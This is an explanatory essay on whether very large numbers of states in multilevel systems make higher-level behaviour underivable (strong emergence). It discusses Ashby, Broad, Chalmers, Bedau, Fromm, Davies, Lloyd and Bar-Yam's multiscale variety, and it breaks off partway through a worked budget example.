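# Strong emergence from very large numbers of states in multilevel systems

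## States, levels and what "not derivable" can mean

Emergence occurs when a whole has properties or behaviour that none of its parts has. A cup of water is fluid, for example, though no single molecule in it is. The philosopher G. H. Lewes introduced the term in 1875, and most of the argument since then has concerned how far someone who knew everything about the parts could work out the behaviour of the whole. Strong emergence is the thesis that some wholes behave in ways nobody could work out from the parts, even in principle. Philosophers who defend it today usually have consciousness in mind. Some complexity scientists defend it on different grounds, arguing that a system with many interacting parts and several levels has so many possible states that no one could derive its higher-level behaviour from the lower level. Whether that follows depends heavily on what "derive" means, and the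 word has at least four meanings in this literature.

### States and variety

A state is a complete specification of every part of a system at one moment. A row of N switches, each either up or down, has 2^N states, because each added switch doubles the count. This exponential growth is called the combinatorial explosion. For N = 400, there are about 2.6 × 10^120 states, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is usually estimated at around 10^80.

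The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and organisms), called the size of such a set its "variety". Principia Cybernetica Web's *Variety* reproduces his definition, in which variety is either the number of distinct elements or the base-2 logarithm of that number, measured in bits. Joslyn and Heylighen (1992), in *Variety*, write the logarithmic version as V = log2(|S|), where S is the set of all states the system can be in. For N two-valued parts, V = log2(2^N) = N bits.

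So the variety of the same row of 400 switches can be given as 2.6 × 10^120, the number of possible states, or as 400 bits, the number of zeros and ones needed to specify the row's present state. The number of states creates a difficulty at 400 parts for an argument that requires someone to go through them all, but not for one that requires only the present state and a rule for reaching the next.

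The number of states also depends on what the observer can distinguish. *Quantity of Variety* summarises an example from Ashby's textbook, *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, of a semaphore with two arms that can each take eight positions. There are 64 combinations, but a distant observer who cannot tell the left arm from the right can distinguish only 36. In addition, 2^N is an upper limit. If a rod connects all 400 switches so that they move together, the row has two states and a variety of one bit. This is an example of what Joslyn and Heylighen call constraint, where the actual variety is smaller than the potential variety, and it is very common in real systems.

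In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), Ashby asks whether a family of five people is a system of 5 parts or of 10^25 atoms, and answers that size has to mean the number of distinctions an observer makes. He calls a system "very large" when a definite observer with definite resources cannot observe it completely, control it completely or carry out the calculations. He adds that size by itself does not invalidate any of his theorems, since he proved them without restriction on the number of states, but it may affect whether anyone can apply them to a real material system.

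### Levels and coarse-graining

A level is a description of a system in variables of a given grain. A cell is large-scale compared with a molecule but small-scale compared with an animal, so Bedau (2002), in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, treats the micro/macro distinction as relative to context and to the interests of the person drawing it. Coarse-graining is one way to get from a finer description to a coarser one. It groups detailed states into classes and ignores the differences within each class.

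In this example, a spin is a tiny magnet that points up (+1) or down (−1), so four spins have 16 states. An observer who records only their average, m = (s1 + s2 + s3 + s4)/4, can see five values (−1, −½, 0, ½ and 1), which correspond to 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1 states. In general, N spins have 2^N states and N + 1 possible averages. With 400 spins, recording only the average reduces 2.6 × 10^120 possibilities to 401, or 400 bits to just under nine. About 10^119 states have an average of zero, and the observer cannot tell them apart. Whether the average now is enough to predict the average later depends on how the spins interact.

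Ryan (2007), in *Emergence is coupled to scope, not level*, argues that the word "level" combines two things: resolution, which is how finely a description distinguishes states, and scope, which is how much of the system it covers. If two descriptions differ only in resolution, some map C sends each microstate to its macrostate, as averaging does for spins. Anyone who can detect a property in the macrostate can therefore detect it in the microstate by first applying C. Ryan concludes that a change of resolution never produces a genuinely new property, though C may be very hard to find, and in the worst case no algorithm computes it.

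A change of scope can produce a new property. Ryan's example is a Möbius strip built from triangles. The whole strip has one side, but removing any triangle leaves a strip with two. If Ryan is right, a huge number of microstates in each class can make the coarse description hard to derive, but it cannot make the coarse property new.

### Cellular automata

Many of the examples in this debate come from cellular automata, which are among the simplest systems with parts, a law and interesting large-scale behaviour. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each in one of a few states. Time advances in steps, and at each step the same rule determines every cell's new state, using only its present state and those of its neighbours. In the best-known case, John Conway's Game of Life, each cell is live or dead and has eight neighbours. A live cell with two or three live neighbours stays live, a dead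 cell with exactly three becomes live, and every other cell is dead at the next step. Some starting patterns produce gliders, groups of five live cells that reappear one square further along a diagonal every four steps, although the rule contains nothing about gliders or motion. A board of 20 by 20 cells has 2^400 possible patterns, and the same short rule applies to all of them.

### Four senses of "derivable"

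The behaviour of a whole is derivable in the weakest sense if it is **determined**, meaning that fixing the parts and their relations fixes the whole. Philosophers say that the whole supervenes on the parts, so the whole cannot differ unless the parts differ. Shalizi (2025), in *Emergent Properties*, says this is equivalent to the higher-level property being a function of the lower-level ones, as the average is a function of the spins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* distinguishes two strengths of necessity. The parts may fix the whole unconditionally, or only given the laws of nature that happen to hold.

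A question about a family of cases is **decidable** if a single algorithm answers it for every case and always halts. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program eventually stops. Because patterns in Life can work as a general-purpose computer on an unlimited grid, no algorithm can tell, for every starting pattern, whether the pattern eventually dies out. This question is undecidable even though Life's rule completely determines each step. Particular cases may still be trivial, such as a lone live cell, which dies at once. *A deductive argument for strong emergence based on the Halting Problem*, by Murialdo, Cespedes and Cifuentes, bases its case for strong emergence on Turing's result.

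**Feasible.** A result may be computable and still demand more time, memory or energy than is physically available. Consider the closed board of 20 by 20 cells. It has only 2^400 patterns, so every run must repeat a pattern within that many steps and then cycle forever. An algorithm that always halts therefore exists: run the board until a pattern repeats, and see whether the cells died out. Now ask how many of the possible starting patterns die out. The same procedure answers this too, but it takes 2.6 × 10^120 runs, which no computer will ever complete. The question is decidable, and by this method at least the answer is not feasible. (Someone might find a shortcut.)

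Ashby's example of infeasibility is the nineteenth-century physicist who tries to follow every particle of a gas with Newton's mechanics. Feasibility depends on the question as much as on the system, since Shalizi observes that the pressure and temperature of the same gas are predictable well in advance.

**Inferable from the parts.** In this sense, how the whole behaves is derivable if someone could discover it by studying parts, or groups of parts, without ever observing the whole. The philosopher C. D. Broad set out this sense in 1925, and one of his examples is a pair of taps. Someone who has measured the flow from each tap separately cannot conclude that both together will deliver the sum, because if they share a pipe, each may run more slowly when the other is open.

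Life gives a cleaner case. An experimenter who has seen only boards with one or two live cells has seen everything die, and cannot learn from them that three live neighbours bring a dead cell to life. Larger patterns are still fully determined, and anyone who has the rule can compute them step by step. Bedau makes the general point that when a part's behaviour depends on its neighbours, knowing how it behaves alone or in a few simple settings does not reveal how it behaves in all of them. Conversely, physicists can learn the laws of colliding particles from small experiments, so the motion of a gas can be inferred from its parts, but calculating it for every particle is out of reach.

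### The archangel, and weak and strong emergence

In *The mind and its place in nature*, Broad calls a property of a whole emergent if nobody could deduce it, "even in theory", from complete knowledge of the parts in isolation or in other wholes. A clock's behaviour is not emergent, because someone who has never seen a clock can predict it from the clock's construction and general rules about springs and rigid bodies learned elsewhere. Broad thought the properties of silver chloride were emergent. He accepted that silver and chlorine completely determine these properties, but he thought chemists could learn the law connecting the elements to the properties only by studying samples of silver chloride itself. He saw no contradiction in the properties being determined by the parts but not deducible from them.

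He also took care to keep difficulty of calculation out of it. The mathematics might be overwhelming in practice, he conceded, but he called this a trivial qualification: "Let us replace Sir Ernest Rutherford by a mathematical archangel, and pass on." The archangel can do any calculation and can see atoms as easily as people see haystacks. If ordinary mechanical laws govern chemistry, he can deduce everything about ammonia from its microscopic structure except what it smells like. If chemistry is emergent, he can no more predict silver chloride without a sample than a human chemist can. Broad's chemical examples did not last, because quantum chemistry soon began to close the gap between physics and chemistry. The test did. It is awkward for any argument from the number of states, since an observer with unlimited powers of calculation is exactly the one whom large numbers do not trouble. (Broad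 wrote eleven years before Turing's proof, and "any calculation" leaves it unclear whether the archangel could settle undecidable questions.)

The modern vocabulary is close to Broad's. In *Varieties of Emergence*, Chalmers (2002) calls a higher-level phenomenon strongly emergent when truths about it "are not deducible even in principle" from truths about the lower level, and weakly emergent when it is merely unexpected given the lower-level principles. Gliders are weakly emergent because they can be deduced from the rule and the starting pattern with enough calculation. Chalmers sees one clear case of strong emergence, consciousness, which he thinks depends on the brain through an additional law of nature. He thinks a being of unlimited intellect could deduce chemistry, biology and economics from all the physical facts and all the facts about consciousness.

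Chalmers also considers an intermediate possibility, in which such a being has only the low-level laws and the initial conditions and cannot derive the higher-level facts from them. Presumably it could not derive all the low-level facts either, because if it could work out where every atom goes, it could work out the higher-level facts from that. So anyone who claims that a flock or an economy is underivable in this way must also claim that the laws of physics, as they stand, do not fully settle what its particles do. This is a strong claim, and Chalmers knew of no compelling evidence for it outside the case of consciousness.

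Bedau uses "weak" and "strong" differently. In his weak emergence, the parts fully determine the system's behaviour, but someone can derive it only by simulating the system step by step. His strong emergence requires higher-level properties with their own causal powers, which no combination of the parts' powers explains, and he finds no evidence that it plays a role in contemporary science. For Chalmers, a strongly emergent phenomenon will probably also be weakly emergent, because it is unexpected too, but on Bedau's definitions nothing can be both. In *Precis of Metaphysical Emergence*, Wilson (2024) takes weak emergence to be compatible with physicalism, roughly the view that everything is ultimately physical, and strong emergence to be incompatible with it. *Emergence's Collapse Problem* reports that she also denies that a failure of deduction is distinctive of strong emergence.

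By "emergence", scientists often mean something milder than any of the philosophers' strong versions. Chalmers noted that complexity theorists typically invoke weak emergence. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems*, a survey by Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), first describes emergent phenomena as ones that the properties of individual components cannot explain, and then, citing Bedau, says that interactions among those components account for many of them. The term "strong emergence" is also used in a milder sense. Jochen Fromm applies it to levels separated by a combinatorial explosion, but he does not mean that a new fundamental force appears there. A reader who takes "not derivable, even in principle" in Chalmers's sense will see a challenge to physics, when the argument may support only the claim that the derivation is infeasible.

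### The claim and the five positions

The claim under examination comes from Francis Heylighen (1991), Paul Davies (2004) and Fromm (2005). It holds that when a system has many interacting parts and several levels, its possible states become so numerous that nobody can derive the behaviour of the higher levels from the lower ones, even in principle. It is one of five positions on why wholes surprise people who know the parts:

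- Higher levels escape the lower-level laws because there are too many states for any possible computation to cover.
- Some constraints belong only to the whole, so that no examination of the parts or of smaller groups of parts reveals them.
- Some large-scale properties are undecidable, and no algorithm can compute them in every case, however much time it has.
- Everything about the whole follows from the parts, but the only way to find it out is to simulate the system or watch it.
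- Higher levels have simpler laws of their own, which allow prediction without following the parts at all.

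## The view that higher levels escape lower-level laws because there are too many states

### Heylighen's criteria

The Belgian cybernetician Francis Heylighen, in *Scientific Publications*, an annotated list of his own work, summarises the paper from which this line of argument starts, *Modelling Emergence* (1991). There he defines emergence as a process that no fixed model can describe, where a model is a set of distinctions that stays the same throughout. He sorts cases of emergence by four criteria:

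- variety, which here means the number of states open to the system that emerges
- whether the changes that produce the system, and the pressures that decide which changes last, come from inside it or from outside
- the number of levels
- whether the constraint that holds the system together is absolute or contingent, so that it could have been otherwise

Heylighen (1989), in *Self-organization, Emergence and the Architecture of Complexity*, illustrates two of these. Carbon dioxide in the air is an external condition for a plant but an internal product of the larger system of plants and animals, so what counts as "inside" depends on where one draws the boundary. A crystal or an ant trail has two levels, the parts and the pattern, while organisms and societies have many, because each whole is part of the next.

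His explanation of the many levels comes from Herbert Simon, who argued in 1962 that complex things form more easily from stable subassemblies than from all their parts at once, because fewer pieces have to come together by chance at each step. Levels can therefore both add to a huge space of combinations and make it easier to search.

In 1989, Heylighen made only a modest claim about prediction, that even if a search's rule lets us predict which state it will try at step N, we cannot tell whether that state will be stable until the search reaches it. This is close to Bedau's weak emergence. The 1991 abstract makes the stronger claim that traditional formal and computational models cannot represent the more general types of emergence, because new distinctions appear along the way. Of the four senses of "derivable", the one this claim comes closest to denying is that the whole can be inferred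 from the parts.

### Fromm's Type IV

In *Types and Forms of Emergence* (2005), the computer scientist Jochen Fromm noted that these criteria overlap, since a system with several levels will have more variety than a system with one. He built a scale of four types of emergence, based mainly on how the whole acts back on its parts.

| Type | What distinguishes it | Examples | Predictability, according to Fromm |
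|---|---|---|---|
| I, nominal | No feedback from the whole to the parts | A clock, a computer program, the pressure of a gas | Predictable |
| II, weak | Feedback from the whole to the parts, either damping or amplifying | Flocks, ant colonies, market prices, fads | Predictable in principle |
| III, multiple | Many feedbacks, learning, adaptation | Zebra stripes, stock markets, gliders in Life, ecosystems | Chaotic or not predictable |
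| IV, strong | Several levels and an astronomical number of states | Life, culture | Not predictable in principle |

The last column is rough. Gliders sit in Type III, though anyone who has Life's rule can predict where a lone glider will go.

Each of the two main examples of Type IV starts with a new code, the genetic code for life and language for culture. In both, the number of possible strings soon reaches 10^120, which is roughly the number of operations the universe could have performed so far. Fromm takes this figure from Davies. With 20 kinds of amino acid, a protein of ordinary length comes close to the limit. English has about 100,000 words, so there are (10^5)^24 = 10^120 possible strings of 24 words, nearly all of them nonsense. Fromm concludes that the laws of atomic physics cannot contain the behaviour of organisms, and that biological laws have no direct control over what people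 say and write. The conclusion about language is surely right, but the number of possible strings is weak evidence for it. English is not in the genes because children learn it from other people, and that would be just as true of a language with ten words.

Fromm adds that an intermediate level shields the top and bottom levels from each other. As long as the intermediate level stays the same, replacing the bottom level would not change the top. His toy example is a general-purpose computer built from patterns in Life. It can run the same programs as any other computer, and the theory of what computers can do is not part of the theory of Life.

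This explains well why a biologist can ignore particle physics, but it does not rule out deriving the higher level from the lower one. If the atoms fix the intermediate level and the intermediate level fixes the top, then the atoms fix the top, and someone could derive in two steps what was too hard to derive in one. Fromm says that strongly emergent systems supervene on the levels below them, so he accepts that the lower levels determine the whole. His argument therefore has to rely on the number of states to prevent the derivation.

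He denies that the calculation is feasible, writing that even a very short rule "makes no sense if the calculation takes several billion years". He also says that so many combinations make any deterministic rule impossible. That claim is too strong, because the Game of Life has one short deterministic rule that covers a vast number of combinations.

### Landauer's premise

In *Emergent Biological Principles and the Computational Properties of the Universe*, Davies tries to draw a stronger conclusion from infeasibility. He starts from the standard objection to strong emergence, which is that if the laws of physics determine what every atom in a cell does, they leave "no room at the bottom" for a further law of biology to make any difference. A calculator of unlimited power, such as Laplace's demon or Broad's archangel, could work out the cell's behavior from its atoms, and the supposed biological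 law would be either redundant or false.

Davies replies that no such calculator could exist, and that this affects what the laws of physics are. He takes the premise from Rolf Landauer, who worked on the physics of computing. Landauer rejected the usual view that laws are exact mathematical statements that hold whether or not anyone can compute their consequences. Calculation is a physical process, carried out with real matter in a limited time, and in 1967 he wrote that a sensible physics "should not invoke calculative routines that in fact cannot be carried out". On this view, a law does not really determine what a system will do if working out the result would take a calculation too large for the universe.

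The argument then runs as follows:

1. A law of physics constrains a system only as far as a computer made from the resources of the real universe could calculate the result.
2. Those resources are finite.
3. Some systems have so many possible configurations that predicting their behaviour would take more than the universe has.
4. For those systems, the lower-level laws do not fully fix what happens.
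5. A higher-level law can therefore govern them without contradicting the lower-level ones.

Without the first step, the argument shows only that the prediction is infeasible. Davies uses that step to deny that the parts and their laws determine the whole, and he speaks of the "causal openness" of systems above a certain complexity. He thinks biological principles would complement physics where physical laws do not fully determine what happens, rather than override it.

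Much therefore depends on whether to accept Landauer's premise, and no obvious experiment would settle that. In the mathematical case, nobody will ever finish counting the patterns that die out on the closed board in Life. Someone who thinks the rule still fixes their number has rejected the mathematical counterpart of the premise, and will probably find the physical version hard to accept too.

### Lloyd's bound

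The figure for the second step comes from Seth Lloyd (2002), in *Computational Capacity of the Universe*. He begins with a theorem by Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin, which says that a system with energy E can perform at most 2E/πħ elementary operations per second. Here ħ is the reduced Planck constant, and an operation is a change to a fully distinguishable state, such as the flipping of a bit. The part of the universe from which light has had time to reach us has a volume of about (ct)^3, where c is the speed of light and t the age of the universe. If matter has density ρ, its energy in that volume is about ρc^2 × (ct)^3. Multiplying by the rate of operations and by the time available gives

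number of operations ≈ ρc^5t^4/ħ ≈ 10^120.

Lloyd drops factors such as 2π, and says that keeping them would raise the result to about 10^123. Because the universe is close to the density at which its expansion balances gravity, we can write the same number as (t/t_P)^2, where t is the age of the universe and t_P is the Planck time, about 5.4 × 10^−44 seconds. The limit therefore grows as the square of t.

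Lloyd takes the number of bits a system can hold to be the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct quantum states available to it. Matter and radiation can hold about 10^90 bits. If the gravitational field can also store information, the limit rises to about 10^120. The larger figure relies on the holographic principle, a conjecture about quantum gravity that the information a region can hold is proportional to the area of its boundary rather than its volume.

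Davies uses 10^120 as the limit for both operations and bits. Lloyd's figure for operations is the same whether or not gravity is counted, so counting it matters only if the predictor has to store its results as well as compute them.

### Sixty amino acids

Davies next asks how large a system has to be before it passes the limit. His test case is the claim that nobody could deduce how well a protein works as an enzyme by applying physics to its string of amino acids. A chain of n amino acids has 20^n ≈ 10^(1.3n) possible sequences. He supposes, crudely, that each amino acid can take five orientations, which gives 5^n ≈ 10^(0.7n) shapes for each sequence. Altogether there are 20^n × 5^n = 100^n = 10^(2n) structures, and

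10^(2n) > 10^120 when n > 60.

Counting only sequences and not shapes, the number of possibilities, 20^n, exceeds 10^120 when n is greater than 92. Genes have four kinds of base, so the number of possible sequences is 4^n ≈ 10^(0.6n), which exceeds 10^120 at about 200 bases.

Real proteins have between about 60 and 1,000 amino acids, and 100 is typical of a small one. Most genes have around 1,000 bases. Davies finds it striking that a limit derived from cosmology, without using any biology, is so close to the size of the smallest working biological molecules. He suggests that these molecules work partly because of organising principles that nobody has yet identified.

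The thresholds are not very sensitive to the bound, because they depend only on its exponent. With a bound of 10^90 instead of 10^120, they become 45, 69 and 150. This means that the match does not depend on the exact cosmology, but also that a wide range of very large numbers would have produced a similar match.

Davies himself notes that part of the information about shapes is probably compressible and that approximations may greatly shorten the calculation. Stable proteins need shapes at or near an energy minimum, which are a tiny fraction of the total. Real proteins also fold far too quickly to have tried every shape, so there must be shortcuts, which a calculation could also use, as protein structure prediction programs now do. He leaves open whether all chains fold by shortcuts or evolution selected the ones that do. Because of these caveats, he offers 92, a figure that ignores shapes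 entirely, as an alternative to 60.

Another caveat is that the bound grows with the age of the universe. Davies expects the number of bits the universe can contain to level off at about 10^122, because the dark energy that drives its expansion sets a permanent horizon, though the number of bits processed will keep rising. A rise to 10^122 moves the lowest threshold only from 60 amino acids to 61. Even that small shift has an odd implication, since a molecule just above the threshold today could later come fully under the laws of physics without changing. Davies accepts something like this in *The problem of what exists*, a paper based on a 2005 lecture. He suggests that the laws were imprecise just after the big bang and have become sharper as the universe's capacity to compute has grown.

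A bigger problem is that the count covers every possible protein. A biochemist who wants to know whether a particular chain will work already has its sequence, so the factor 20^n drops out. The number of shapes alone, 5^n, does not pass 10^120 until the chain has about 172 amino acids. Even then, nobody has to list the shapes to follow what the molecule does. A protein of 100 amino acids has a mass of about 2 × 10^−23 kg, and by the formula Lloyd uses, it can pass through at most about 10^28 distinguishable states in a second. Lloyd also points out that a quantum computer could simulate any system with local interactions using no more energy, and no larger a space of states, than the system itself has. A second of folding is therefore some 90 orders of magnitude below the bound, and including the surrounding water narrows that gap by only a few orders of magnitude.

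The argument is stronger if the higher-level law is about the whole set of possibilities. Suppose a principle picked out, from all chains of 100 amino acids, the ones that would make good enzymes. Nobody could derive it by checking the chains one at a time, but the number of chains does not rule out that someone might derive it another way. That number also does not show that such a principle exists, only that one would not conflict with physics if Landauer was right.

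The later paper adds a case in which the number of states matters more directly for a single system. Entangled particles cannot be fully described by listing the state of each one. Describing a general entangled state of 400 two-state particles takes 2^400 coefficients, or about 10^120, while describing the settings of 400 ordinary switches takes only 400 bits. Some entangled states have short descriptions, but most do not. Davies argues that the universe cannot hold enough information to specify a general state of this size, and he predicts that a quantum computer with more than about 400 entangled components will not work as advertised.

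This is the strongest version of the argument because here the huge number is the length of one state's description, and an experiment could refute it. It still needs Landauer's premise. By Lloyd's count, 400 two-state particles hold 400 bits, and the shortage appears only if something has to write out all the coefficients separately.

### Counting possible biospheres

In *Biocosmology*, Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2022) ask whether the possible states of living things could add noticeably to the number of possible states of the universe. They put the holographic limit on that number at about e^(10^124). They are comparing two numbers of possible states, whereas Davies compared a number of structures with a number of operations.

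Their simplest cell has 1,000 genes, each coding for 1,000 amino acids, which allows 20^1,000,000 possible genomes, or about 10^(10^6). A biosphere with ten million such species could take about 10^(10^13) forms. If each of the roughly 10^22 planets in the observable universe had such a biosphere, there would be about 10^(10^35) possible arrangements. That is still far below the limit, and including multicellular organisms does not change the result. The team can exceed the limit by counting every subset of the possible genomes as a possible biosphere, but a typical biosphere counted this way would need more matter than the observable universe contains.

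What does pass it is a rule for how possibilities multiply. Kauffman's "adjacent possible" is the set of things that one further step could make from what exists already. The team models its growth with the TAP equation (for Theory of the Adjacent Possible):

M_(t+1) = M_t(1 − μ) + Σ α_i C(M_t, i), summed from i = 2 to M_t.

M_t is the number of kinds of thing at step t, μ is the fraction that disappears at each step, C(M_t, i) is the number of ways to choose i of them, and α_i sets how readily such a combination yields something new. If nothing disappears and every combination succeeds, two kinds of thing become 3, then 7, then 127, then about 10^38, then about 2^(10^38), and one more step takes the number far beyond the cosmic limit.

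The number of possibilities explodes because the model counts each new combination as a new part, which can combine again with its own components. Real growth is much slower, so the α's must be tiny. The team says that its results are "far from being firmly established". The result also depends heavily on what is counted. The number of physically realisable arrangements of organisms stays below the limit, and the model exceeds it by adding possibilities that the universe may never have enough material to make.

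Cortês and colleagues do not take a single position on whether the number of states prevents derivation from physical laws. They accept a fixed set of laws and say that the detailed physical properties of a heart are consequences of them. But they argue that derivation is not feasible, because no computer that fits inside the observable universe could work out which proteins will exist a thousand years from now. They also say at one point that deriving today's biosphere from first principles is impossible in principle, and later that their purposes do not require them to decide whether it is. The claim that it is impossible in principle relies on Kauffman's view that nobody can state in advance the variables a future biosphere will need, which does not depend on how many states there are.

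### The collapse problem

Fritzman (2024), in *Collapsing Strong Emergence's Collapse Problem*, uses limits of the same kind to defend Broad's emergence against the collapse problem, an objection from the philosopher Elanor Taylor. By Broad's test, table salt's solubility in water is emergent if nobody could deduce it from complete knowledge of sodium and chlorine. Taylor points out that sodium has the property of forming a water-soluble compound when it combines with chlorine in the right way, and that chlorine has a matching property. Complete knowledge of the two elements would surely include these properties, so anyone who had it could deduce that salt dissolves. The same argument works for any property of any whole, so nothing would be emergent.

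One reply is to exclude such properties from knowledge of the parts, but Taylor argues that any such exclusion is arbitrary. Fritzman includes them and asks how many there would be. At pressures between 20 and 200 gigapascals, sodium and chlorine can form compounds other than NaCl, such as NaCl3 and Na3Cl, so complete knowledge of sodium has to cover every pressure, every temperature and every other substance that might be present. To collapse every case of emergence, someone would need this knowledge for everything that could combine with anything. Fritzman argues that it would exceed estimates of the information in the universe, which run from about 6 × 10^80 bits for ordinary matter to about 10^123 for the holographic limit, and that the deductions would take longer than the age of the universe. He concludes that strong emergence is everywhere.

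The obvious objection is that Broad put no limit on his archangel's memory, and that the question is whether the property follows from the facts about the parts, not whether anyone could store those facts. Fritzman answers that a physicalist cannot appeal to a deducer outside physics, and that Broad asked only for "the most complete knowledge", which can mean the most that is physically possible. He adds that the relations of deducibility themselves take up information, so they cannot all exist. This last claim goes beyond saying that the deduction is infeasible and comes close to denying that the parts determine the whole. To support it, Fritzman, like Davies, needs to assume that facts exist only where the universe has room to record them.

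The argument has weaknesses even if we grant that assumption. Fritzman estimates how much information the universe has but not how much the deductions would need, and a single law can cover a range of pressures without a separate entry for each. He also allows that any particular case might turn out not to be emergent, so the argument does not show that the solubility of salt, or any other named property, is emergent. His own example counts against the argument, because the researchers who made NaCl3 and Na3Cl had first predicted them with an algorithm for working out crystal structures.

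## The view that some constraints belong only to the whole

In *A Mathematical Theory of Strong Emergence Using Multiscale Variety* (2004), Yaneer Bar-Yam of the New England Complex Systems Institute argues for strong emergence without relying on large numbers of states. His main example has eight conceivable states, of which only four can occur. He looks for strong emergence in the ensemble, the set of states a system can be in together with their probabilities. He argues that an ensemble can obey a constraint that no amount of watching the parts, or groups of parts, would reveal. Of the four senses of "derivable", he denies only that the whole can be inferred from the parts.

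### Types 0 to 3

Bar-Yam numbers four kinds of emergence:

- **Type 0** is the gap between a list of parts and the whole. Knowing which atoms a thing contains does not tell anyone how they are arranged.
- **Type 1**, weak emergence, remains when the observer also knows where every part is and how the parts interact. Extracting the large-scale behaviour is then difficult but possible in principle.
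- **Type 2**, strong emergence, comes from a constraint on the ensemble as a whole.
- **Type 3**, also strong, depends on something outside the system. A description of a key does not include which door it opens.

Fromm calls Bar-Yam's use of "strong emergence" "a bit idiosyncratic". Unlike Fromm's own Type IV, Bar-Yam's Type 2 doesn't require several levels or an astronomical number of states.

Bar-Yam works with ensembles because physicists cannot repeat an experiment on one exact microstate. They repeat it on systems prepared in the same way and measure an average over the states that this preparation allows. They also cannot detect a constraint on the ensemble from a single state, because one observation does not show which other states the constraint rules out.

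### Three bits with an odd total

Take three bits, each ON (1) or OFF (0), and require the number of ON bits to be odd. Four of the eight combinations satisfy the rule, and they are equally likely:

100, 010, 001, 111.

Each bit is 1 in two of the four states, so on its own it looks like a fair coin. Any pair of bits takes each of the values 00, 01, 10 and 11 in exactly one state, so the pair looks like two independent coins. But any two bits determine the third, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they differ.

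*Self-Organization, Emergence, and Constraint in Complex Natural Systems* (2015) treats Bar-Yam's rule as a restriction on a space of possible states. For three bits, that space is the eight corners of a cube, and the rule allows four corners, no two of which share an edge. Ignoring one bit is like looking at the cube straight through a face. The four allowed corners then appear as the four corners of a square, so the rule can't be seen from any face.

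The same holds for any number of bits N. The rule allows 2^(N−1) states, and any N − 1 of the bits look completely random. Someone could study a row of 400 switches 399 at a time and never find the constraint. An engineer who tests components only singly or in small groups would also miss such a constraint. Ryan's Möbius strip is similar because removing any one piece destroys the property.

### Multiscale variety

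Bar-Yam measures this effect with a quantity he introduced in *Multiscale variety in complex systems* (2004). V(k) is the amount of information, in bits, that applies to k or more parts at once. D(k) = V(k) − V(k + 1) is the amount that applies to exactly k parts.

Allen, Stacey and Bar-Yam (2014), in *An Information-Theoretic Formalism for Multiscale Structure in Complex Systems*, show how to compute these values from entropies. The entropy of a group of parts is the average number of bits needed to specify its state, and when all the group's states are equally likely, it is the base-2 logarithm of their number. For three parts, let S1 be the sum of the entropies of the single parts, S2 the sum of the entropies of the three pairs, and S3 the entropy of all three parts together. Then

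V(1) = S3

V(2) = S2 − 2 × S3

V(3) = S1 − S2 + S3.

In the parity example, each of the three bits has an entropy of 1, each of the three pairs has 2, and the whole has log2(4) = 2, so S1 = 3, S2 = 6 and S3 = 2. Therefore V(1) = 2, V(2) = 6 − 4 = 2 and V(3) = 3 − 6 + 2 = −1. The scale-specific values are D(1) = 0, D(2) = 3 and D(3) = −1. D(1) is zero because any two bits determine the third, so no bit carries information of its own.

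The values of V(k) always add up to the total entropy of the parts taken one at a time, which is N for N fair bits. Connecting the parts differently only moves information from one scale to another. Allen and colleagues compare four systems of three fair bits:

| System | Possible states | V(1) | V(2) | V(3) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three independent bits | 8 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Three identical bits | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
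| Two identical bits and one independent bit | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Three bits with a parity rule | 4 | 2 | 2 | −1 | 3 |

The last two systems have the same number of possible states, so counting states cannot tell them apart.

For a parity rule on N bits, the general formulas are

V(k) = Nδ(k,1) + (−1)^k C(N − 1, k − 1)

D(k) = Nδ(k,1) + (−1)^k C(N, k),

where δ(k,1) is 1 when k = 1 and 0 otherwise, and C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r things from n. For N = 4, V(1) = 4 − 1 = 3, V(2) = 3, V(3) = −3 and V(4) = 1, which add up to 4. From V(2) onwards the signs alternate, and Bar-Yam takes these oscillations, with their negative values, to be the distinctive mark of strong emergence.

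### What a negative value means

In the parity example, bits a and b share no information if c is unknown. Once c is known, they share one full bit, because each then determines the other. V(3) is the first amount minus the second, 0 − 1 = −1. It is negative because learning c creates a dependence between a and b. The −1 also corrects for overcounting. Each of the three pairs shares one bit once the remaining bit is known, which makes three bits in all, but the whole system has only two.

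Allen and colleagues add that nobody could describe this shared information on its own, because the description would have to contain −1 bits. In *Multiscale Complexity/Entropy* (2004), Bar-Yam finds negative values in another simple system and suggests that they represent "negative knowledge, i.e. incorrect expectations". Similarly, he says in the emergence paper that information from large-scale observation turns out to be wrong at a finer scale and needs correcting there.

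This is harder to accept for larger systems. With ten bits, V(6) is 126 bits, although nine bits are enough to specify the system's state, so V(6) cannot be the length of a description. Bar-Yam attributes the size of such values to the many subgroups that the constraint affects. Allen and colleagues also propose a different measure, the marginal utility of information, which is the information each bit of the best possible description gives about the parts, summed over all of them. It is 1 for N independent bits, N for N identical bits, and N/(N − 1) for N bits with a parity rule. The parity value is 3/2 for three bits and 10/9 for ten, so by this measure a long row of bits with a parity rule is almost the same as a row with no rule.

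Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam (2022), in *A Formal Definition of Scale-dependent Complexity*, find a further problem with V(k). They want Ashby's law of requisite variety to hold at every scale, and with V(k) it does not. Under this law, a system needs at least as many different responses as there are situations that call for different responses. Suppose a system of two independent bits copes with its surroundings, and someone adds a parity bit. The system can still do everything it did before, but its V(k) at scale three falls from 0 to −1.

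Their replacement divides the system into smaller and smaller pieces and records how much information the two new pieces share at each cut, which is never negative. In the parity example, separating c from a and b gives one bit, and then separating a from b gives zero, so the values are 2, 1, 0. The system with two identical bits has the same values if the first cut separates one of them from the rest. If the first cut removes the independent bit instead, the values are 2, 0, 1, so comparing several ways of cutting still distinguishes the systems. The parity constraint is real, but the negative number depends on one way of counting information.

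### A fixed budget

Bar-Yam's social example is an organisation with a fixed total budget. A group that wants more money has to find another that will take less, so the constraint on the whole affects every subgroup. In his simplified version, each of four members gets either one unit more or one unit less, and the changes must add up to zero. So two members must gain and two must lose, which can happen in six ways.

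The entropies are 1 for one member, about 1.918 for a pair, and log2(6) ≈ 2.585 for both three members and all four, since any three fix the fourth. Adding these over all pairs and all triples gives

V(1) = 2.585

V(2) = 4 × 2.585 − 3 × 2.585 = 2.585

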